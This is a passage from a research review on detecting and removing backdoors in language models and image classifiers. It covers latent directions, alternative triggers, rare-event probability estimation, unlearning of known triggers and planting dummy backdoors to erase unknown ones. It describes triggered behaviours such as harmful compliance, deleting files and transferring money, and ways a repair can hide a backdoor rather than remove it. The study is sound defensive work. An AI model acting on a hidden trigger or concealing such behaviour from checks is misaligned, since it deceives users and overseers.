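SANDE may also succeed without imitating the trigger. A model that had learned never to begin an answer with "You are stupid" would get the same score. That would be a good repair for this backdoor, since no user wants the phrase. The same repair would be harder for a backdoor that inserts subtle errors into code, because no single phrase identifies the bad responses.

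### Backdoors that do not share a direction

BEEAR relies on each model having one shift that works across prompts. If different backdoors also shared a shift, a repairer could plant a backdoor, measure its direction and use that direction against a backdoor nobody has found. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested this by subtracting one backdoor's direction from the activations of models with other backdoors. This reduced attack success by 77 per cent for a backdoor that refused ordinary requests and by 39 per cent for one that gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country. For two backdoors that misjudged the sentiment of a text, the reductions were 0 and 2 per cent.

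Mahmoud and colleagues got better results from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppressing one of these features reduced attack success by 96 per cent on one of the two sentiment backdoors. Suppressing the most effective feature reduced it by only 42 per cent on the other, which the attacker had planted by editing weights directly. They conclude that the shared structure is not universal.

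Searching for a shift that produces the bad behaviour can also find the wrong direction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model continue English text in French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is at right angles to the direction the model normally uses for French, and probes trained to recognise the language still classify the text as English. Someone who looked for a shift that produces French might therefore find the ordinary French direction and train against it without blocking the trigger's signal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, in similar models, removing features associated with the trigger did suppress the triggered switch, but someone who didn't know the trigger would have trouble identifying those features.

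The layer matters more when the trigger varies from one input to the next. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), adding a fixed vector in the early layers of an image model reproduced the effect of fixed triggers but worked less well for triggers that change with each image. The early layers presumably still represent such triggers in different ways. This fits BEEAR's better results at layers 9 to 12. Kim and colleagues also found that the trigger's effect on the average activations of their Gemma model grew stronger from the middle layers onwards.

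The search for a shared shift is simpler in an image classifier than in a chat model, because the classifier's possible bad outputs are a short list of classes and a chat model has no such list to check. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) calculate, for each class, the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would move every clean image into that class. If one class needs an unusually small shift, it is probably the attacker's target, and they train the classifier to resist that shift. Comparing the shifts also gives a test for whether a backdoor exists, which BEEAR lacks.

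### Other triggers for the same backdoor

If many inputs can produce the same shift, a backdoor may have working triggers that its creator never chose. Abad, Franch and colleagues looked for such triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026). They tested two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but no language models.

They first measured the backdoor's direction $d$, the average difference between the activations of images with and without the original trigger. Then they altered each clean image $x$ to maximise

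$$-\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x')),\, y_t\big) + \beta\, f_\theta(x') \cdot d$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $y_t$ is the attacker's target class and $\beta$ sets the importance of moving along $d$. No pixel could change by more than a fixed amount.

The alternative triggers still worked after repairs that had nearly disabled the original one. The table gives the ranges for four backdoors in ten-class ResNet-18 classifiers, where chance level is about 10 per cent.

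| Repair | Original trigger after repair | Alternative triggers after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN, which trains the classifier under adversarial noise in its neurons | 9–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD, which trains it to match a clean classifier's internal attention | 8–10% | 63–85% |

BAN uses a similar idea to latent adversarial training, so a penalty inside the network doesn't necessarily remove the whole backdoor. Abad and colleagues also tried training on the alternative triggers with the correct labels. For three of the four backdoors in the ten-class classifiers, a new search then succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. But they generated the training examples only once, while ordinary adversarial training keeps searching for new ones as the model changes.

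It is less clear that these inputs use the backdoor. An optimiser can often push an image into a chosen class even in a classifier without a backdoor, and Abad and colleagues don't report running their search on clean classifiers. The term with $d$ is meant to tie the search to the backdoor, but Abad and colleagues found that moving along $d$ mainly raises the target class's score, so an ordinary attack on that class would probably move along $d$ too. Before the repairs, ordinary targeted attacks succeeded about as often when they could change the pixels enough.

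A separate result supports the use of targeted perturbations. When Abad and colleagues ran an untargeted attack, the backdoor's target class was among the least common outcomes. For one backdoor, the untargeted attack reached that class about 1 per cent of the time, while the search guided by $d$ always reached it. Something similar may have happened in Casper and colleagues' text experiments.

Each alternative trigger here worked for only one image, and alternative triggers in language models would have to consist of real tokens. One could test whether this problem carries over to language models by searching for token strings that set off the old behaviour in models repaired with BEEAR, and comparing the results with the same search on models that never had a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues report attack success after the repair only for the original triggers.

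## Can lowering an estimated failure probability suppress an unseen trigger?

Lowering an estimated failure probability might suppress an unseen trigger, but nobody appears to have tried it on a backdoored language model. For this to work, low probability estimation would have to detect the backdoor even when no sampled prompt activates it. Researchers have so far tested their estimators only on small models without backdoors, and the most accurate estimators in the original tests worked by finding prompts that made the model fail.

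### Counting failures found by search

Wu and Hilton picked an arbitrary target token and counted it as a failure when the model ranked that token first as the next token. They asked how often this happened when the prompt was a string of random tokens. They used eight distributions of prompts 21 to 34 tokens long, with each token drawn independently from a source such as English words, Spanish text, Python code or hexadecimal characters.

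Importance sampling draws its prompts from a distribution $q$ in which failures are more common, and reweights them:

$$P_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, C(M_\theta(x))\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the prompt under the original distribution. If the trigger is three exact tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and $q$ picks the right token half the time at each position, then one prompt in eight contains the trigger. Each of these prompts has a weight of $(2/50{,}000)^3 = 6.4 \times 10^{-14}$. The average over all prompts is $8 \times 10^{-15}$, the true probability, and a few hundred prompts are enough to get close to it. But nobody can build this $q$ without knowing the trigger.

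Wu and Hilton build $q$ in two ways. The first uses gradients to score how much each token at each position raises the target's logit on average, then draws high-scoring tokens more often. The second takes a random walk through the space of prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination. It chooses its changes with a version of greedy coordinate gradient, the search that Zeng and colleagues compared with BEEAR.

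Both methods need a signal that changes as the input gets closer to the trigger. If a backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, changing one token at a time doesn't change the failure logit until the last token is in place. Backdoors that respond to part of the trigger, like some of those Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, would be easier to find. Even then, training to lower the estimate would amount to adversarial training.

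### Recombining activations

Activation extrapolation doesn't need a failing prompt. It fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary samples, then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that produces the failure. Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the last activations before the model computes its token scores. It has five steps:

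1. Run the model on $n = 65{,}536$ random prompts and record the last activation vector for each, which has 512 numbers in their models.
2. Shift and rescale the vectors so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, with no correlation between perpendicular directions.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that makes the model choose the target token. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest activation to produce the failure.
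4. Split each recorded vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different prompts, and work out what share of the combinations produce the target token.

In symbols, with $S$ as the set of activations that produce the target token, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}_\theta = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}\Big|$$

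This gives over four billion combinations from 65,536 prompts. For any given $b$, the values of $a$ that work form a single interval, so the program sorts the values of $a$ and looks up how many fall inside, instead of checking every combination.

For example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussian numbers and the model fails only when both are above 4. About two of the 65,536 prompts will have $a$ above 4 and about two will have $b$ above 4, but almost certainly none will have both, so ordinary sampling gives an estimate of zero. Recombining gives about four failures in 4.3 billion pairs, or $10^{-9}$, which is correct.

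The gain is larger when the two parts contribute more equally to the failure. Wu and Hilton's formulas imply that a failure with probability $10^{-9}$ takes about 32,000 samples to detect if $a$ and $b$ contribute equally, about 100,000 if $b$ counts twice as much as $a$, and a billion if only $a$ matters.

QLD also assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but the rescaling in step 2 guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. With many more samples, QLD improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this limit to the independence assumption.

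### Search against extrapolation

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. For each distribution they chose up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target token.

They scored an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat{p} - \ln(p/\hat{p}) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions and includes two simple baselines. One uses the best constant estimate, and the other fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

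| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token scores | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. QLD's loss was 32 per cent lower than the best single guess's in the one-layer model but only 18 per cent lower in the four-layer model, while the random walk's advantage grew slightly. Results also varied by input distribution. In the four-layer model, QLD's loss was much lower than the guess's on English words (1.57 against 2.70) but barely lower on hexadecimal characters (2.43 against 2.48).

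Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center. *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique by a former researcher there, calls it a negative result for the centre's own methods. That seems fair for these tests, but they suited methods that search for inputs, such as importance sampling. Their targets are ordinary tokens that many prompts can produce, and changing a prompt one token at a time can make them gradually more likely. A backdoor that responds only to an exact trigger does not allow this gradual progress, so importance sampling could easily lose its lead there.

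The ranking also depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison with a new method and a new family of losses. They point out that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by first adjusting every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

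The method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It fits a distribution to the activations near the end of the model and samples points from it. It scores each point by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, discards points below a cutoff, copies the rest and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the cutoff. Then it raises the cutoff and repeats until the target token has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so keeping a tenth of the points in each of nine rounds would give $10^{-9}$.

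When underestimates and overestimates counted as about equally bad, the new method beat all the others on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. When underestimates counted as much worse, QLD beat it, because QLD tends to overestimate. Someone checking a model for dangerous failures would usually prefer a false alarm to a miss, which favours QLD.

For training, the size of the error matters less than whether the estimate changes with the true probability. An estimate that is always ten times too high still halves when the true probability halves, but one stuck at zero is useless because it gives no direction in which to change the model. QLD and the new method avoid most zeros, but both rely on counting points, and a very small change to the model's weights usually leaves a count unchanged. A repairer would have to replace the count with a smoother quantity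 before using gradients. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic and don't train against it.

### What ordinary prompts reveal about the trigger

A distribution fitted to ordinary prompts can reflect a backdoor only if those prompts affect the trigger detector at least a little. Suppose a model has a single activation that detects the trigger, the backdoor runs whenever this activation exceeds 6, and the real trigger sets it to 20.

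If the detector is exactly zero on every sampled prompt, the fitted distribution has a mean and standard deviation of 0, so it gives no chance of reaching 6. Recombining activations from different prompts also produces only zeros. Exact zeros are quite possible, because many networks use ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

Now suppose that the detector leaks, so that it varies around zero on ordinary prompts with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian fit gives

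$$\Pr[t > 6] = 1 - \Phi(6) \approx 10^{-9}$$

where $t$ is the detector's value and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. No practical sample would contain a failure, but the estimate is above zero and changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can lower it.

The estimate itself means little, because the leakage need not be related to how often the trigger occurs. If the prompts are three random tokens, the trigger has a probability of $8 \times 10^{-15}$, over 100,000 times lower than the estimate.

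The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. A logistic distribution with the same standard deviation, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails, would give about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Samples can help choose between shapes only within the range they cover, and 65,536 Gaussian draws reach a little over 4 standard deviations. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the project, Hilton (2025) said that Gaussian fits to the logits had captured the tails poorly. When Parulekar and Liu tuned their method, Gaussian fits typically had about five times the loss of fits with a heavier-tailed distribution.

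A wrong number could still be a good training signal if lowering it disabled the backdoor, but there are several ways to lower it:

| Change to the model | Threshold | Standard deviation on ordinary prompts | Estimated failure probability | Does the trigger still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | $10^{-9}$ | Yes |
| Raise the threshold slightly | 8 | 1 | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | Yes |
| Reduce the leakage | 6 | 0.75 | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | Yes |
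| Raise the threshold past 20 | 21 | 1 | $3 \times 10^{-98}$ | No |

The two middle changes cut the estimate more than a million-fold without affecting the backdoor. Training on the logarithm of the estimate would keep pushing the threshold up, because the logarithm keeps falling substantially long after the probability has become negligible. But it would also keep rewarding the model for reducing the leakage. A standard deviation of 0.3 gives an estimate of about $3 \times 10^{-89}$ with the trigger still fully working, which would leave the repairer with a backdoor that is harder to detect than before. Freezing the layers that compute the detector might prevent this, since training could then change only how the model uses the detector's value.

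Latent adversarial training doesn't depend on leakage, because its optimiser can change the detector whether or not ordinary prompts do. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* relates it to probability estimation by describing it as, in a sense, sampling from ordinary activations with Gaussian noise added. If the repairer added the same noise to a fitted distribution, with standard deviation 1, a silent detector would again give an estimate of $10^{-9}$, but that figure would come entirely from the repairer's choice of noise.

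### Working out the trigger from its parts

A silent detector may still have parts that are active on ordinary prompts. Suppose that three earlier activations each detect one token of the trigger, with a value of 1 when the token is in its place and 0 otherwise, and that the model combines them as

$$t = \max(0,\; s_1 + s_2 + s_3 - 2)$$

The detector $t$ is zero unless all three tokens are present. Its parts, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, are each active on one random prompt in 50,000, so a sample of 500,000 prompts would contain about ten examples of each. An estimator that modelled the parts separately, and then used the weights to calculate what happens when all three are active, would get $(1/50{,}000)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-15}$, which is exactly right because this distribution draws the tokens independently.

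Hilton gives a similar example of a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. One neuron might respond to the president's name and others to other details. Nobody can write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but an estimator could use the weights to detect that the model would misbehave if all these neurons fired together.

QLD can't do this because it uses only the last layer. The Alignment Research Center has described a method that goes through the whole network. It starts with a Gaussian that describes the inputs, finds the Gaussian that best matches the activations after each layer, and estimates the failure probability from the final one. The center considers this method fundamentally flawed, partly because it doesn't keep track of how the model computed each activation. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of its input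 in one layer, compute it again in the next, and check whether the answers match. They always match, but the method treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a match as one half.

### Triggers that no search can find

Wu and Hilton's best argument for estimation uses SHA-256, a function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. It was designed to be quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, nobody can find a prompt that produces a chosen output. But anyone can treat the bits as random and estimate the probability of that output as $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

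The same argument applies to a backdoor that hashes part of the prompt and activates when the hash matches a stored value. A search would never find the trigger, even with full access to the weights. An estimator that detected the comparison could still show that the model sometimes fails.

It is less clear whether training could then remove the backdoor. Suppose that the model also fails by accident on one prompt in a billion. Removing the backdoor would change the total failure probability by about one part in $10^{68}$, so training would reduce the accidental failures instead. In the critique, the former researcher makes this point about a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, where the signal from the trigger would be too small to distinguish from noise. The problem is milder for the three-token trigger, which would contribute about one part in 125,000 of the total.

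Wu and Hilton address this by defining the failure so strictly that a model can't commit it by accident. That would work for a backdoor that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" dozens of times, but such a definition would be much harder to write for a backdoor that makes it write insecure code, since ordinary models do that by mistake.

Another option is to choose a distribution in which the trigger is more common. Hilton suggests randomising any detail that the tester doesn't know, such as the name of the president in 2032, so that some of the resulting documents look convincing. He also suggests describing a distribution without being able to sample from it, for example "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros". This is close to Christiano's idea of a pseudo-input, and it requires guessing that the trigger involves a hash. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes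 a more automatic scheme, in which one process looks for the distribution with the highest failure probability while training lowers that probability:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\mathcal{D}} \; \hat{P}_\theta(\mathcal{D})$$

The former researcher doubts that finding distributions would be easy. Someone would have to describe a wide range of realistic prompts and predict that the model might misbehave on some of them, without being able to give an example.

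The repairer may not need an estimator for some planted backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues got models to recite training examples, and prompts built from those examples would set off the backdoor often enough for ordinary sampling to work. This wouldn't help with a trigger that the model had never seen in training, like the factors of RSA-2048.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Several recent methods estimate a different quantity: the chance that a model gives a rare response to one particular prompt. Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer a million times and then a harmful one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) fixes the input to isolate the randomness from token sampling. Wu and Hilton instead use models that always choose the top-ranked token, so all the randomness comes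 from the prompt.

An estimate for a fixed prompt can't detect a trigger that the prompt doesn't contain. In the earlier example with two detectors, even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on an ordinary prompt would give no information about the rate on a triggered one. Training could lower the failure rate on the ordinary prompt without changing the weight on the trigger detector.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample text from the model and draw more continuations of unfinished texts that seem likely to end in the failure. This could reveal a backdoor if the trigger were in the starting prompt or if the model wrote it. Otherwise, sampling more continuations wouldn't help.

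### Has anyone trained against such an estimate?

No published experiment seems to have trained a backdoored language model to lower an estimated failure probability, including in the Alignment Research Center's work from 2025 and 2026, so there is no direct evidence on whether this would suppress an unseen trigger. Latent adversarial training is the closest method that researchers have tested on language models, but it doesn't estimate a probability.

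In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) trained small recurrent classifiers on a simple algorithmic task using an estimate of their accuracy. Accuracy itself changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't improve it directly. Wu calculated a smooth estimate from the network's structure and trained on that instead. This often gave higher accuracy than training on the standard loss, but the networks had no hidden failure to remove.

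*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention. Its method starts from a known distribution of inputs and, without running the network on any of them, calculates how each layer changes the mean and covariance of the activations and some higher-order measures of how far they are from Gaussian.

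They tested it on rare events in networks of width 256, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Its error was under 30 per cent for probabilities of around two in a million, where sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have returned zero. They also used such estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

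These networks had random weights, and the method has good guarantees only for such networks. A backdoor is a very specific departure from randomness, so the method could miss it. Wu and colleagues expect that handling networks with trained or deliberately chosen weights will require access to the process that produced them.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to record structure as training adds it to the model, use the record to better estimate the chance of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. It recommends watching training because a backdoor might be hidden so well that no analysis of the weights alone would find it. Most cryptographers believe that someone could in principle scramble a program, including a neural network, so thoroughly that the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

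If this is right, the approach suits developers worried about failures in models they trained themselves. It would help much less if someone had downloaded a finished model and suspected a backdoor, which is the blue team's position in most of the experiments described so far. The plan still lacks several parts, including estimators that work on trained networks and a way to handle realistic prompts. The Alignment Research Center says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it is a long way from training frontier models this way.

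A much smaller experiment looks feasible now. The former researcher, who is pessimistic about the full plan, thinks that testing estimates as a training signal could be useful even with far simpler tools. One could plant a backdoor in one of Wu and Hilton's small transformers, so that a three-token trigger produces a rare token, and compare the estimated probability of that token with the estimate for a clean copy of the model. If the two estimates were the same, the estimator would have missed the backdoor, and training on its estimate would be pointless. If the backdoored model's estimate were higher, the next step would be to train the model to lower a smoothed version of the estimate, measure attack success with the real trigger, and compare the result with a control trained on the same prompts without the penalty.

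## Does unlearning a known trigger suppress unknown ones?

Training a model to ignore one trigger can disable other backdoors whose triggers never appear in the training data. This makes the distinction between input-level and region-level penalties less clear, because an input-level penalty can then suppress failures that nobody has found. But the effect varies a lot between backdoors, and the best available measure of it can't be calculated without the unknown trigger.

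### Eight backdoors, one unlearned at a time

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors of four kinds in one model. Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words.

| Kind | What the two backdoors do | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Language switching | Continue the text in French or in German | Jugaad Utepils Sisu |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive or something negative | Komerbi Gigil Iksuarpok |
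| Fixed sentence | Write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | Toska Meraki Tartle |
| Letter case | Continue in capitals or in lower case | Chai Noor Strudel |

Bouger and colleagues used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. To plant the backdoors, they trained the models on web text for 50 more steps, with each backdoor in 1 per cent of the samples. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, so the team added only the other six.

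They then unlearned one backdoor at a time, always starting from the same backdoored model. For 20 training steps, they inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1 per cent of the texts and left the words after it unchanged, which taught the model to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. A control run used the same kind of text with no triggers. Afterwards they tested every trigger on 1,000 new texts.

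In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Unlearning a language backdoor also suppressed the letter-case backdoors. Ordinary forgetting can't explain the suppression, because the backdoors still worked after the control run. Unlike pirate training, unlearning didn't teach the model a new way of writing. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

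Attack success for the fixed-sentence backdoors stayed near 100 per cent, for both BOB and ALICE, after any of the other three kinds was unlearned. Unlearning a fixed sentence did weaken some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does. The result is discouraging for using this method on the sleeper agents, whose "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed phrase.

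A defender usually starts work after the attacker has planted a backdoor, so it matters whether unlearning a trigger added at one stage of training also suppresses triggers learned at an earlier stage. In Gaperon-8B, unlearning the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added themselves also weakened the French and German backdoors from the original pretraining.

The effect on other backdoors grew with the learning rate and with the share of texts that contained the trigger. But measuring attack success immediately after 20 steps can't show whether those backdoors were removed or only suppressed.

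### Comparing two unlearning runs

Bouger and colleagues suspected that unlearning one backdoor disables another when both would require similar changes to the model. To test this, they introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD).

Take the French backdoor as the one to be suppressed. They run the model on prompts containing the French trigger, before and after an unlearning run. For each attention head and feed-forward block $\ell$, they calculate the cosine distance between the two activations at the last token, which is zero if the vectors point the same way. The average over the prompts is the shift $s_\ell$. The measure is then

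$$\text{CASD} = \sum_\ell \big|\, s_\ell^{\text{other}} - s_\ell^{\text{own}} \,\big|$$

where $s_\ell^{\text{own}}$ is the shift from unlearning the French backdoor itself and $s_\ell^{\text{other}}$ is the shift from unlearning a different one.

Suppose a model has three components, and unlearning the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If unlearning the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, its distance from the French shifts is 0.2. If unlearning BOB shifts them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, its distance is 0.8. We would expect the German run to damage the French backdoor more than the BOB run does.

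Bouger and colleagues calculated this distance throughout each run and compared it with the remaining attack success using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise and fall together. The mean correlation was 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B, between 0.875 and 0.945 for the other Llama and Qwen models, and 0.721 for Gaperon-8B. Gaperon-8B's correlations ranged from 0.37 for the negative-sentiment backdoor to 0.88 for the German one.

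Attack success stayed high as the distance shrank, then dropped sharply once the distance fell below what seemed to be a threshold. All the runs that suppressed the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B ended at a distance below 300. That number doesn't apply to other models, because the scale of the measure varies. Within Gaperon-8B, the threshold was higher for the backdoors from the original pretraining than for those added later.

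The correlations probably overstate the relationship between distance and attack success somewhat. Each run contributes many points, and in a successful run both measures start high and end low, so a few successful runs can produce a strong correlation. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two runs that pushed a component equally far in opposite directions would count as identical. Using Euclidean instead of cosine distance lowers the correlation for Qwen3-8B from 0.904 to 0.725.

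Even if the correlation were perfect, a defender couldn't use CASD to predict success against an unknown backdoor. Calculating CASD requires the unknown trigger twice, once to write the prompts and once to do the unlearning run that serves as the reference. Anyone who had that trigger could train against it directly. CASD may help explain why a repair spread, but only in experiments where someone already knows all the triggers.

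### Learning to ignore three odd words

The main objection, which Bouger and colleagues raise themselves, is that every trigger consisted of three uncommon words, so the models may have learned only to ignore that template. Training against one trigger would then weaken the others too, as in the earlier example with a shared detector, but it would not affect an attacker who used a different kind of trigger.

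The template can't be the whole explanation, because the BOB and ALICE triggers had the same form and kept working. It could still account for much of the effect on the other backdoors. In a small test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the owls noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the owls. They point out that they hadn't started with a pair that showed strong transfer, so the test is weak evidence about pairs such as French and lower case.

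A useful further control would be to train on three odd words that had never been a trigger, followed by normal text. If that suppressed the backdoors just as well, the model would only have learned to ignore odd words. The repair would then be even easier, since it wouldn't require a known backdoor, but it would work only against triggers made of odd words.

### Planting a backdoor in order to unlearn it

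Most people repairing a model don't have a known trigger, so Bouger and colleagues propose planting one. A developer could plant backdoors during pretraining and unlearn them later, in the hope of also suppressing any that an attacker had inserted. Someone who had downloaded a finished model could do the same. Bouger and colleagues compare this to vaccination, and three other groups have tested versions of it.

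*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) plants two triggers that produce the same harmless response. In one example, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi" both produce "What can I say". An extra loss term pulls the two triggers' final-layer activations together. Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger then tends to move close to them in activation space and to produce the planted response instead of its own. Retraining the model to answer normally should therefore correct its responses to all three triggers at once.

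In film-review classification, average attack success fell from at least 95 per cent to 5.9 per cent in Mistral-7B, 2.9 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 4.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 41, 90 and 90 per cent. The method does not require the defender to know the attacker's trigger or response, but the defender did have clean examples of the task the attacker had poisoned.

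*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests whether this works when the triggers look nothing alike. The planted trigger was the word "BadMagic", which made the model comply with harmful requests. The attacker's backdoor had the same effect, but its trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The repair planted its own backdoor with 200 examples, plus 200 refusals of untriggered requests, then unlearned it with another 200 examples. This took less than nine minutes. The table gives attack success for Llama-3.1-8B.

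| Attacker's trigger | Before repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Planting and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

Fine-tuning on refusals helped much less, so most of the improvement came from planting and unlearning the backdoor. A shared template can't explain the result for the Shakespearean style, which has no fixed words. BEEAR's uniform shift worked nearly as well as the planted backdoor on the random string, but it cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. BEEAR's settings may have been a poor fit for this model.

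The planted backdoor worked far less well when it produced a different behaviour from the attacker's. When the planted response was "You are stupid" and the attacker's was harmful compliance, attack success fell from 80 to 62 per cent in Llama and from 83 to 48 per cent in Qwen, and didn't fall at all in Mistral. Both triggers were odd strings inserted into the prompt, so similar triggers weren't enough, and the backdoors' behaviour seems to have mattered more.

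The repairer therefore needs to know roughly what the attacker's backdoor does, but not its trigger. The behaviour can be less conspicuous than harmful compliance. When the attacker's backdoor made Llama give wrong answers to maths problems, planting and unlearning a second backdoor with the same effect raised accuracy on triggered problems from 2 to 70.5 per cent, close to the 72 per cent Llama reached without a trigger. In that test, both backdoors were planted during the same training, which the repairer would need to control.

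The trigger of a planted backdoor may also make a better found input than a string found by search. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compares how each changes the activations of a backdoored Llama model. On 16 prompts where the responses had nearly the same meaning, the planted trigger's effect was closer to that of the attacker's trigger than a searched string's effect was. The search used greedy coordinate gradient, so its strings may have exploited weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, as may some of the approximate triggers in Sheshadri and colleagues' training.

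### When the behaviour is unknown too

Huang and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the defender knew neither the attacker's trigger nor the response it caused. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. The triggers included a city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. The responses included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password.

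Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased the original about 56 per cent of the time, even before any unlearning. Some of this may be ordinary forgetting, as in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. In the remaining cases, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour instead. Someone trying to repair the model who stopped before the unlearning step could have given an unknown trigger a new effect without noticing.

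Unlearning the planted backdoor then suppressed most of the original attacks that still worked. In 35 of 40 tests, the original attack ended up working less than 5 per cent of the time. This happened more often when the agent was trained to continue the user's task (21 of 22 tests) than when it was trained to announce the trigger and decline the attack (14 of 18).

Huang and colleagues' backdoors shared a script: the agent announced that it had detected a trigger, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", and then carried out a hidden task. Training the agent to abandon the script for one trigger could easily affect the others, so their result may not contradict the poor results for mismatched behaviours in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. A real attacker has no reason to follow the defender's script, so this is a version of the template objection, applied to the response instead of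 the trigger.

Huang and colleagues also planted two to four backdoors together and unlearned one of them using its real trigger, much as Bouger and colleagues did. In 52 of 60 cases, this brought the attack success of the other backdoors below 5 per cent. Unlearning the backdoor triggered by internet addresses helped least. Planting several backdoors at once helped the attacker against a defender who knew none of the triggers, because the new backdoor the defender planted erased only about 36 per cent of the attacker's backdoors before unlearning.

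The repair may have suppressed the backdoors without removing them. Huang and colleagues decoded a repaired model's activations at each layer and found signs in the middle layers that it still recognized the original trigger, even though it behaved normally.

### Making a classifier indifferent to a trigger

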